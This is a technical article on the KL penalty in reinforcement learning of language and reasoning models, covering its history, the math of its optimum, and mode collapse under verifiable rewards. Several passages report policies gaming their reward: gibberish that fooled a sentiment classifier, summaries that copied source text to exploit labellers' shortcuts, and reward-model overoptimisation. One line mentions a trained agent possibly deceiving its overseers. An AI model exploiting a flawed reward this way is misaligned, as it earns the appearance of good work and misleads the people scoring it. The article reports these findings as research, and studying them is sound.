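# Weakening or removing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

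## The KL penalty before reasoning models, 2017 to 2023

In the reinforcement learning of language models, a KL penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers a model's score as its answers drift away from those of a fixed earlier model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers began using the penalty to train music and text generators in the late 2010s, and it became a standard part of training language models on human preferences. From 2024 onwards, many developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, weakened the penalty or dropped it.

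### Policy, reward and divergence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it as π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

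A reward is a number r(x, y) that scores an answer. In policy-gradient training, a program samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. It then repeats the process with the updated policy. This requires a way to score the sampled answers, but no examples of good ones. Most of the language-model work described below used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method from 2017 that restrains how far the policy moves in one update.

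Two quantities describe what happens to the distribution along the way. Entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), measures how spread out it is, and equals zero when a single answer has all the probability. KL divergence compares the policy with another distribution, here a reference model π_ref:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and after some training the policy gives each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.193, so the order matters. KL divergence measures any departure from the reference,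 including one towards more variety. In this example the policy became more random, with its entropy rising from 0.50 to 0.69 nats.

The penalised objective puts reward and divergence together:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second subtracts β times the policy's distance from the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the base model that training starts from. The coefficient β is therefore the extra reward needed to offset one more nat of distance. Suppose answer B earns a reward of 1, answer A earns 0, and β = 1. The reference model then scores 0.2. A policy that gives each answer half the time scores higher, at 0.5 − 0.223 = 0.277. A policy that always answers B earns the full reward, but its distance is ln 5 = 1.609, so it has the lowest score of the three,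 −0.609.

A real language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from the answers they have already sampled for training. The usual procedure, as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from a course on post-training, is to run the sampled tokens through both models and subtract the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's. A single answer can produce a negative number, as answer A does in the example above, and only the average over all possible answers is guaranteed not to be negative. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations commonly spread the penalty over the tokens of the answer but give the reward once, at the end.

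### From melodies to human feedback

Control theorists had worked on penalising a controller for departing from some default behaviour since at least 2007, under the name KL control, before the idea was used on language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*, and the published version of 2017 called the method "conservative fine-tuning". They first applied it to music. A network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note wrote aimless tunes, in which 63% of the notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The team wrote a reward function based on rules from a melody textbook (stay in key, resolve leaps, repeat motifs) and trained the network further on it, with a frozen copy of the original as the reference. They maximised E[r]/c − KL, which has the same optimum as the objective above with c in place of β.

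Their reasons had to do with the reward. A handful of rules is an incomplete account of a good melody, and earlier systems that had trained on such rewards overwrote what the network had learned from data. The team wanted the rules to correct certain faults and the songs to supply everything else. They also wanted varied output, and the penalty helps there, because minus the KL divergence splits into two parts:

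$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + H(\pi)$$

One part favours answers that the reference model finds likely. The other, H(π), is the policy's own entropy.

The repeated notes all but vanished, and in the better two of three variants the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6% to about 75%. The team also trained a network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give. The variants that used the original network as a prior stayed above that level through three million training steps. In a listening test with 192 ratings, all three beat the original network. The listeners did not rate the rules-only network, so the test shows that rules plus data beat data alone, but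 not how much the penalty contributed to the listeners' preference. One of the two best-liked variants used only part of the KL term, adding the reference log-probability to the reward and leaving out the entropy.

In a second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The policy had moved towards simple, carbon-heavy molecules, which scored well on other parts of the reward and to which the original network already assigned high probability. A KL penalty offers little protection against a flaw in the reward when the outputs that exploit it are already likely under the reference model.

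*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Human labellers saw four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and PPO then trained the policy to score well with the reward model. This procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each answer, the policy received the reward model's score minus β·ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Averaged over the policy's answers, the subtracted term is the KL penalty.

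The paper gives several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the policy from moving too far outside the range where the reward model is valid. If labellers have judged only samples from the original model, the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable. In the two style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. The team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the definition of those tasks.

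The paper's best-known result came from training without the KL penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy produced the same string for quite different prompts, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average. Adding only an entropy bonus still produced gibberish, so the KL penalty helped by keeping the policy close to a model of ordinary language rather than by adding randomness.

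A bug also showed, by accident, that the KL penalty preserves fluency even when the reward is reversed. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the two errors made the policy seek the lowest ratings but left the pull towards natural language intact. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write nothing else, in fluent English.

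The team fixed β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose a target distance (6 nats for descriptiveness, 10 for sentiment) and used a controller that raised β when the policy was too far away and lowered it when it was too close, by at most 2% per step. Lambert notes that later practice went back to a small fixed β.

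The penalty also did not correct for a reward that measured the wrong thing. The summarising policies stayed near their reference model but still learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of the sentences they produced came straight from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time on news articles and 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, a shortcut the policies had learned to exploit.

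### The tilted distribution

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and most later arguments about the penalty go back to it. Fix a prompt and write out the objective as a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β·ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

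The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting π* into the formula leaves a constant behind:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only when the policy equals π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gets the same result by setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one.

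The tilted distribution π* is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. In the two-answer example with β = 1, answer B gets the weight 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and answer A keeps 0.8, so the optimal policy gives B with probability 0.40. Its objective value is 0.295, compared with 0.277 for the even split. A smaller β moves the optimal policy further towards the highest-reward answers. Halving β to 0.5 raises the probability of B to 0.65, and doubling it to 2 lowers the probability to 0.29.

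The odds of one answer against another under the tilted distribution are their odds under the reference model times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so a reward advantage of β multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The penalty preserves variety in the sense that two answers with equal reward keep the odds they had under the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

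Training may not reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, as in their main runs, PPO's reward was still well below the best available at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Longer training closed most of the gap.

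### Penalised training as Bayesian inference

By 2022 the KL penalty was routine in RLHF, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), considered its motivation not widely understood. If reward is the only goal, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several answers if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of flawed rewards and poor exploration. Neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, because the objective favours only the highest-reward answers, while people want a language model to produce other sentences too. As evidence that collapse occurs in practice, they cite papers on translation, summarisation, dialogue, code and other tasks in which training on reward made output less fluent or less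 varied.

In a footnote, they respond to the objection that some tasks, such as translation and summarisation, need only a single best answer. They reply that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. Methods that sample many answers and compare them can do better, including one for question answering that samples several chains of reasoning. These points support keeping a distribution, but do not show that it should be the reference model's.

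They interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each possibility accounts for the evidence, and rescales the result to get a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. This is literally true if β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the tilted distribution is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. A larger β makes the evidence weaker and the update smaller.

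The network may not be able to represent the exact posterior, so training searches for the closest policy it can represent. As derived above, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), which statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing the target distribution and choosing a method to approximate it are separate decisions. For example, one could approximate the same posterior without reinforcement learning by sampling from the reference model and rejecting unacceptable answers. They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence rather than the reward maximisation. They reason that maximising reward without the divergence makes the policy degenerate, while a method that minimises a slightly different divergence without reinforcement learning gets comparable results.

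The algebra is sound, but the Bayesian reading does not fully describe trained models, and the paper lists some of the gaps. The reading does not explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as other researchers had measured, and it gives little help in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes another gap. Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one successful way of answering and rarely use others that are just as good. The tilted distribution would have kept the original odds between equally good answers, so real training has departed from the Bayesian limit in at least this respect.

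Korbak's result mattered to Hubinger and colleagues because they wanted to know whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor of text, restricted to texts that meet some condition, or has become an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deceiving its overseers. If the result held in practice, a KL penalty would be a way to get the predictor.

### Doubts about the explicit penalty

The first careful measurement of the penalty's benefit was less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy is optimized harder against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward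 models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies, GPT-3 models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the peak came later for larger proxy models, which had a smaller b. The paper attributed the fall mostly to the policy leaving the region in which the proxy had been trained, which Ziegler and colleagues had intended the penalty to limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward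 model, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the original curves as its closest empirical precedent.

Nearly all of these runs had β = 0. To see what the penalty changed, the team varied β in one set of experiments, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, which depended only on the distance. The penalty made the policy settle at some KL distance, and training without a penalty and stopping at that distance has the same effect. The penalty even looked slightly harmful by this measure, since it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The team gave this as its reason for leaving the penalty out of the other runs.

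Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. It also comes from one pair of model sizes, with a network used in place of people. Even with β = 0, the policy was still restrained, because PPO implicitly penalises moving away from a recent copy of the policy, which also slows drift from the starting point. They could not explain why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit one. Their experiment therefore compared two kinds of restraint, in a setting where all the danger came from errors in a learned reward model.

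KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Picking the best of n samples from the initial policy gives a KL distance of only ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, about 6 for n = 1,000, while reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy for a similar gain. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" points out that a small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance, and that other changes could increase the distance without affecting reward. Limiting the KL distance therefore only loosely limits what the policy does.

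Hubinger and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that some restraint on KL matters but its form matters little, with early stopping counting as restraint. They did not think Korbak's convergence proof covered early stopping or PPO's built-in restraint, but they gave limited weight to proofs about the limit of training. They had reservations about what Gao and colleagues had measured. Gold reward measures the quality of answers on prompts like those used in training, whereas the Bayesian argument concerns how the model generalises. At the same KL distance from the initial policy, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalised ones, so they must have been different policies, and equal gold scores do not show how the two would behave on other kinds of prompts.

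## What the training objective asks for as the penalty shrinks to zero

Korbak and colleagues pointed out that with no KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best answer, or on the best answers if several tie. They left open how it would divide the probability among tied answers. This hardly matters for a learned reward model, because its scores almost never tie exactly. But reasoning models usually train on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by a rule, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With such a reward, every correct solution to a problem ties for the top score.

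### The limit with and without ties

Under the tilted distribution, the odds of answer y₁ against answer y₂ are their reference odds times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If y₁ has the higher reward, the exponential grows without bound as β goes to zero and eventually outweighs any reference odds in favor of y₂. So when a single answer has the highest reward, the tilted distribution converges to that answer, in agreement with Korbak's result. When several answers tie for the highest reward, their total probability goes to one, and they share it in the same proportions as under the reference model because the exponent for any two of them is zero at every β.

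Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy approaches a filtered version of the reference model as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. This "filtered model" gives each correct answer y the probability π_ref(y)/p and each wrong answer zero, where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving y and p is its probability of answering the problem correctly. We can sample from the filtered model without training by drawing answers from the reference model until one is correct, which takes 1/p attempts on average.

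The filtered model is also the closest to the reference model of all the distributions that are always correct. To see this, write f for the filtered model and take any distribution q over correct answers. Since π_ref(y) = p·f(y) for every correct answer,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q, f) + \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The last term is the same for every such q, so the distance is smallest when q equals f. For a policy that never fails, the distance is the sum of ln(1/p), which comes from always being correct, and KL(q, f), which comes from changing the relative probabilities of correct answers from those in the reference model.

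### How small a penalty has to be

A right-or-wrong reward has only two values, so the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by a = exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone before rescaling. The success rate of the tilted distribution is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{pa}{1 - p + pa}$$

In other words, the odds of success are multiplied by *a*. The table shows the result for a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time. The last column is β times the KL distance.

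| β | Success rate at the optimum | KL distance (nats) | Penalty, in units of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.09 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 100% to many decimal places | 4.61 | 0.0046 |

Most of the change happens between β = 1 and β = 0.1. Below that, the distance levels off at ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, because a policy can reach complete success at that distance. At β = 0.001, raising the success rate from 1% to 100% increases the reward by 0.99 and the penalty by 0.0046.

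The effect of a given β depends on how hard the problem is. For the optimal policy to succeed 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.15 if the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman concludes that β is hard to interpret, and that a researcher who keeps it fixed across different starting models is comparing different goals. He suggests choosing a target success rate instead, estimating the reference model's success rate p from a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two.

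The same point applies to the problems within one training run, which usually share a single β. At β = 0.2, if the reference model solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy solves it on almost every attempt. If the reference model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy still solves it only 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds more than half the time on any problem that the reference model solves more than about once in 22,000 attempts. At β = 0.01, that threshold is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, a success rate far too low for a training run to sample even one success.

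At such values, the supply of correct samples limits which problems the policy can learn, and the penalty no longer does. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, studied a method that draws all its samples from the reference model in advance and then trains on them with weights proportional to exp(r/β). The method fits the same tilted distribution as penalised reinforcement learning. They found that it needs on the order of 1/p samples per problem for the target to put most of its probability on rare correct answers, and that more passes over the same data cannot supply answers missing from the sample.

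### Whether the target is collapsed by design

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the odds formula to argue that the objective itself causes loss of variety, and that even perfect optimization would not prevent it. They call a region of good answers a mode, and say that a policy has mode collapse when it produces answers from only one or a few of these regions. They give two reasons, which apply to different kinds of reward.

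The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An advantage of 0.1 multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. The effect is the same whether the advantage reflects real quality or noise in the grader, so one of two nearly equal answers can end up with practically all the probability. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus gives the same exponential factor.

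When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β doesn't change this ratio. Reversing the order of the two distributions inside the KL penalty gives a different family of optimal policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for some constant Λ, but answers with equal rewards still keep their reference odds.

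As β shrinks, an answer with a higher reward can become more probable than one that is likelier under the reference model, and the formula predicts the β at which this happens. In a small simulation, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two groups should be equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the trained policies, the first group was more probable at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

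The mathematics is not in dispute, but GX-Chen and colleagues use "collapse" more broadly than Korbak, who used it for a policy that loses the variety of the original model. They count a distribution as multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, the filtered model fails whenever the reference model heavily favors some correct answers over others, even though it preserves the reference odds among correct answers exactly. In the abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they write that weak penalties and equal rewards "tend to specify" targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. For equal rewards, that is true only if the reference model was already concentrated there.

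Researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. As Dymetman notes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually raises pass@1, but pass@k for large k sometimes ends up below that of the base model. The tilted distribution cannot cause this drop, because its success rate is higher than the reference model's on every problem that the reference model solves sometimes but not always, which makes its pass@k higher for every k. The drop must come from the way training departs from this optimum.

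### Rewarding rare correct answers

If the target is the problem, one can change it, and GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses an anchor z, a good answer that the reference model finds likely. Answers with rewards below a threshold keep them. Every answer y at or above the threshold receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

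The less likely an answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. The tilt multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r̄(y)/β), which cancels the factor π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same probability in the target. The bonuses shrink with β. For a correct answer a third as likely as the anchor, the bonus is 0.11 at β = 0.1 and 0.0011 at β = 0.001.

Whether a uniform target is desirable depends on what counts as an answer. For a model that writes out long solutions, a clean proof and the same proof padded with irrelevant sentences are both correct. There are far more padded versions than clean ones, so a uniform distribution over all correct texts would put most of its probability on padded ones. In practice, the method picks its anchor from a batch of sampled answers and adjusts the rewards of that batch, so it only redistributes probability among answers the policy already produces.

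The simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random in a specified format, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs across several values of β and random seeds ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, the model still learned the format and in many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

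The ordinary runs fit the paper's title better than its theory. The tilted distribution would have kept the base model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2, and it never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Any run that settled on 2 had therefore moved away from its optimum, so at least part of the collapse came from the training process.

The gains on less artificial tasks were modest. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a learned reward model, then scored it on creative prompts with a different one. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one, compared with 1.32 for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the larger gain is clearly more than noise. The number of distinct kinds of answer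 rose from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one. By one measure, though, MARA's answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's, and less varied than the untrained model's. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method for the same number of reward calculations, with about the same structural variety.

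### A vanishing penalty and no penalty

Shrinking β towards zero gives a different result from setting it to zero. At any positive β, however small, the objective has exactly one optimum. At β = 0, every distribution over correct answers has the maximum score of 1, including the filtered model, a policy that recites one memorised solution, and every mixture of the two. Dymetman traces the difference to the order of the steps. If we first choose any other distribution and then shrink β, the filtered model scores higher once β is small enough. When the other distribution is also always correct, the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to β and is zero at β = 0.

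Without a penalty, the final policy depends on where training starts and how the updates work. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem: an algebraic solution with probability 0.3, a geometric solution with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Both solutions earn a reward of 1. The filtered model, which keeps only the correct answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, gives the algebraic solution a probability of 0.75 and the geometric solution 0.25.

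One idealised update multiplies each probability by exp(ηr), for some small step size η, and rescales. This is a natural-gradient update, which measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution rather than in the parameters. Both solutions get the same factor every time, so their odds stay at 3 to 1, and training ends at 0.75 and 0.25. The result is the filtered model, the fully correct distribution closest to the policy's starting point, although the objective never refers to that starting point. Shu and colleagues derive the same kind of update, which they call policy mirror descent, by solving the penalised problem repeatedly and using each solution as the reference model for the next round.

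Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. A language model computes a number called a logit for each option, exponentiates it and divides by the total. Let wᵢ be the exponential of the logit zᵢ, W the sum of the wᵢ, and s the current success rate. The gradient of the average reward with respect to zᵢ is πᵢ(rᵢ − s). In continuous time, for each correct answer,

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{w_i}{W}(1 - s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{w_i}\right) = -\frac{1 - s}{W}$$

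The right-hand side is the same for both solutions, so the difference 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ never changes. With starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1, it equals 3.33 − 10 = −6.67. The weight of the algebraic solution grows without limit during training, but the weight of the geometric one can never exceed 1/6.67 = 0.15, so the algebraic solution slowly comes to dominate.

| Success rate | Natural gradient: algebraic, geometric | Plain gradient: algebraic, geometric |
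|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.68, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.74, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.99, 0.01 |

The concentration is slow because it depends on the remaining mistakes, and the factor 1 − s goes to zero as the success rate approaches one. Each tenfold cut in the error rate eventually takes about ten times as long as the one before. The odds between the solutions are 3 to 1 at the start, 8 to 1 if the run stops at 90% success, and 74 to 1 if it stops at 99.9%.

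*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this drift. The paper studies outcomes, such as a final answer or a finished molecule, that many different sequences of steps may produce. For a policy with one logit per outcome, the log-odds of outcome i against outcome j change at the rate πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ, where the advantage A is an outcome's reward minus the current average. When two outcomes have equal rewards, their advantages are also equal, but the more probable outcome still gets the larger update because its probability multiplies the advantage. The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable when the objective is expected reward, whatever the optimization algorithm.

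That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem shows a real bias in the most common kind of update but does not show that the objective requires collapse. The extra factor πᵢ comes from ascending the plain gradient of a softmax policy. In a natural-gradient update of the same objective, the rate is Aᵢ − Aⱼ, which is zero when rewards are equal, so the odds do not move. The paper also describes the odds as growing exponentially, but for equal rewards they grow only in proportion to the square root of training time in the example above, and they stop changing if every answer is correct. A KL penalty also gives the objective an optimum in which both outcomes survive, so it does more than delay the collapse, at least in principle.

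Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an outcome by its current probability, which they estimate from how often it appears in a group of samples. This cancels the factor πᵢ, so the policy can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it by modifying GRPO and training language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark where the task is to produce many different hypotheses that fit the same observations. The share of valid hypotheses that the trained model produced rose from 16% with standard GRPO to 44% with the modified version for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for Boolean models of gene interactions. Standard GRPO scored lower even though it also included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

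The method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, other combinations of group size and scaling cap gave results between 18% and 42%. It also preserves variety only among outcomes. In a grid-world test, standard GRPO stopped reaching one of two equally rewarded destinations. The modified policy kept reaching both, but used only a few of the possible routes to each. A mathematics problem with a single correct final answer has only one rewarded outcome, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of solving it.

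### Training with a very small penalty

In theory, any positive β restores the unique optimum, but the gain in the objective from reaching it can be tiny. In the example with two solutions, a policy that is always correct but splits 0.95 to 0.05 is 0.144 nats from the filtered model. At β = 0.001, correcting the split would raise the objective by 0.00014, which would be very hard to detect amid the random variation in sampled rewards.

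A very small penalty can discourage a policy from repeating one solution verbatim while doing almost nothing to preserve an uncommon method. By the formula for KL(q, π_ref) above, narrowing the filtered model f to q adds β·KL(q, f) to the penalty. Suppose a policy always recites one long solution that has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the filtered model. The divergence is 100 nats, so at β = 0.001 the added penalty is 0.1 in reward, which is a noticeable deterrent. Now suppose the policy instead drops a method found in 5% of correct solutions and otherwise keeps the original proportions. The divergence is then ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, and the added penalty is only 0.00005 in reward.

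When the policy cannot be perfect, a small β also makes accuracy outweigh closeness to the reference. Dymetman compares two policies for a problem with three correct answers. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference proportions among the correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The more accurate policy earns 0.05 more reward, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below about 0.064. He argues that this trade-off arises constantly in real networks. To repeat one correct text, a network only has to learn one likely next token at each position. To match the filtered model, it has to learn probabilities at every branching point that together give all the continuations the right proportions, and a network of the usual kind cannot represent some filtered models.

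He illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first, and it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. The entropy eventually fell to 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

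The model's restriction explains only part of this. A model that sees only one token back can still be correct every time while using three sequences, for example by fixing the first and last tokens and varying the middle one. In the right proportions, such a policy is closer to the reference model than a policy that uses only one of those sequences, so it scores higher at every positive β. The final narrowing to one sequence therefore happened because gradient ascent failed to find the best policy available to the model. Dymetman saw the same kind of failure after removing the restriction, even though the model could then represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, the steep early gains in accuracy moved the policy towards a single sequence before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

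Policies do not always collapse at a small β, though. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) distinguishes variety lost in the optimum from variety lost through optimization, and attributes the loss in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimization. In the paper's toy problem, which has 100 possible actions and two separate groups of equally rewarded ones, GRPO kept both groups at every positive β tested. In self-distillation, by contrast, a copy of the model is shown a correct answer and then scores the policy's attempts. The copy gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the answer it was shown, which is usually a common one, so the optimum itself can favour common solutions over equally correct rare ones. Because the penalty cannot protect variety that the rest of the objective removes, self-distillation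 lost one of the two groups in the same toy problem at every β.

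## From a small penalty to none, 2024 to spring 2025

Between early 2024 and March 2025, the KL coefficient in published recipes for reasoning models fell from 0.04 to 0.001 and then to zero. Most of these recipes are based on GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method.

### How GRPO learns from one group of answers

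PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn, and scores each token against that prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and accurate predictions are difficult because the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. GRPO has no value model. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

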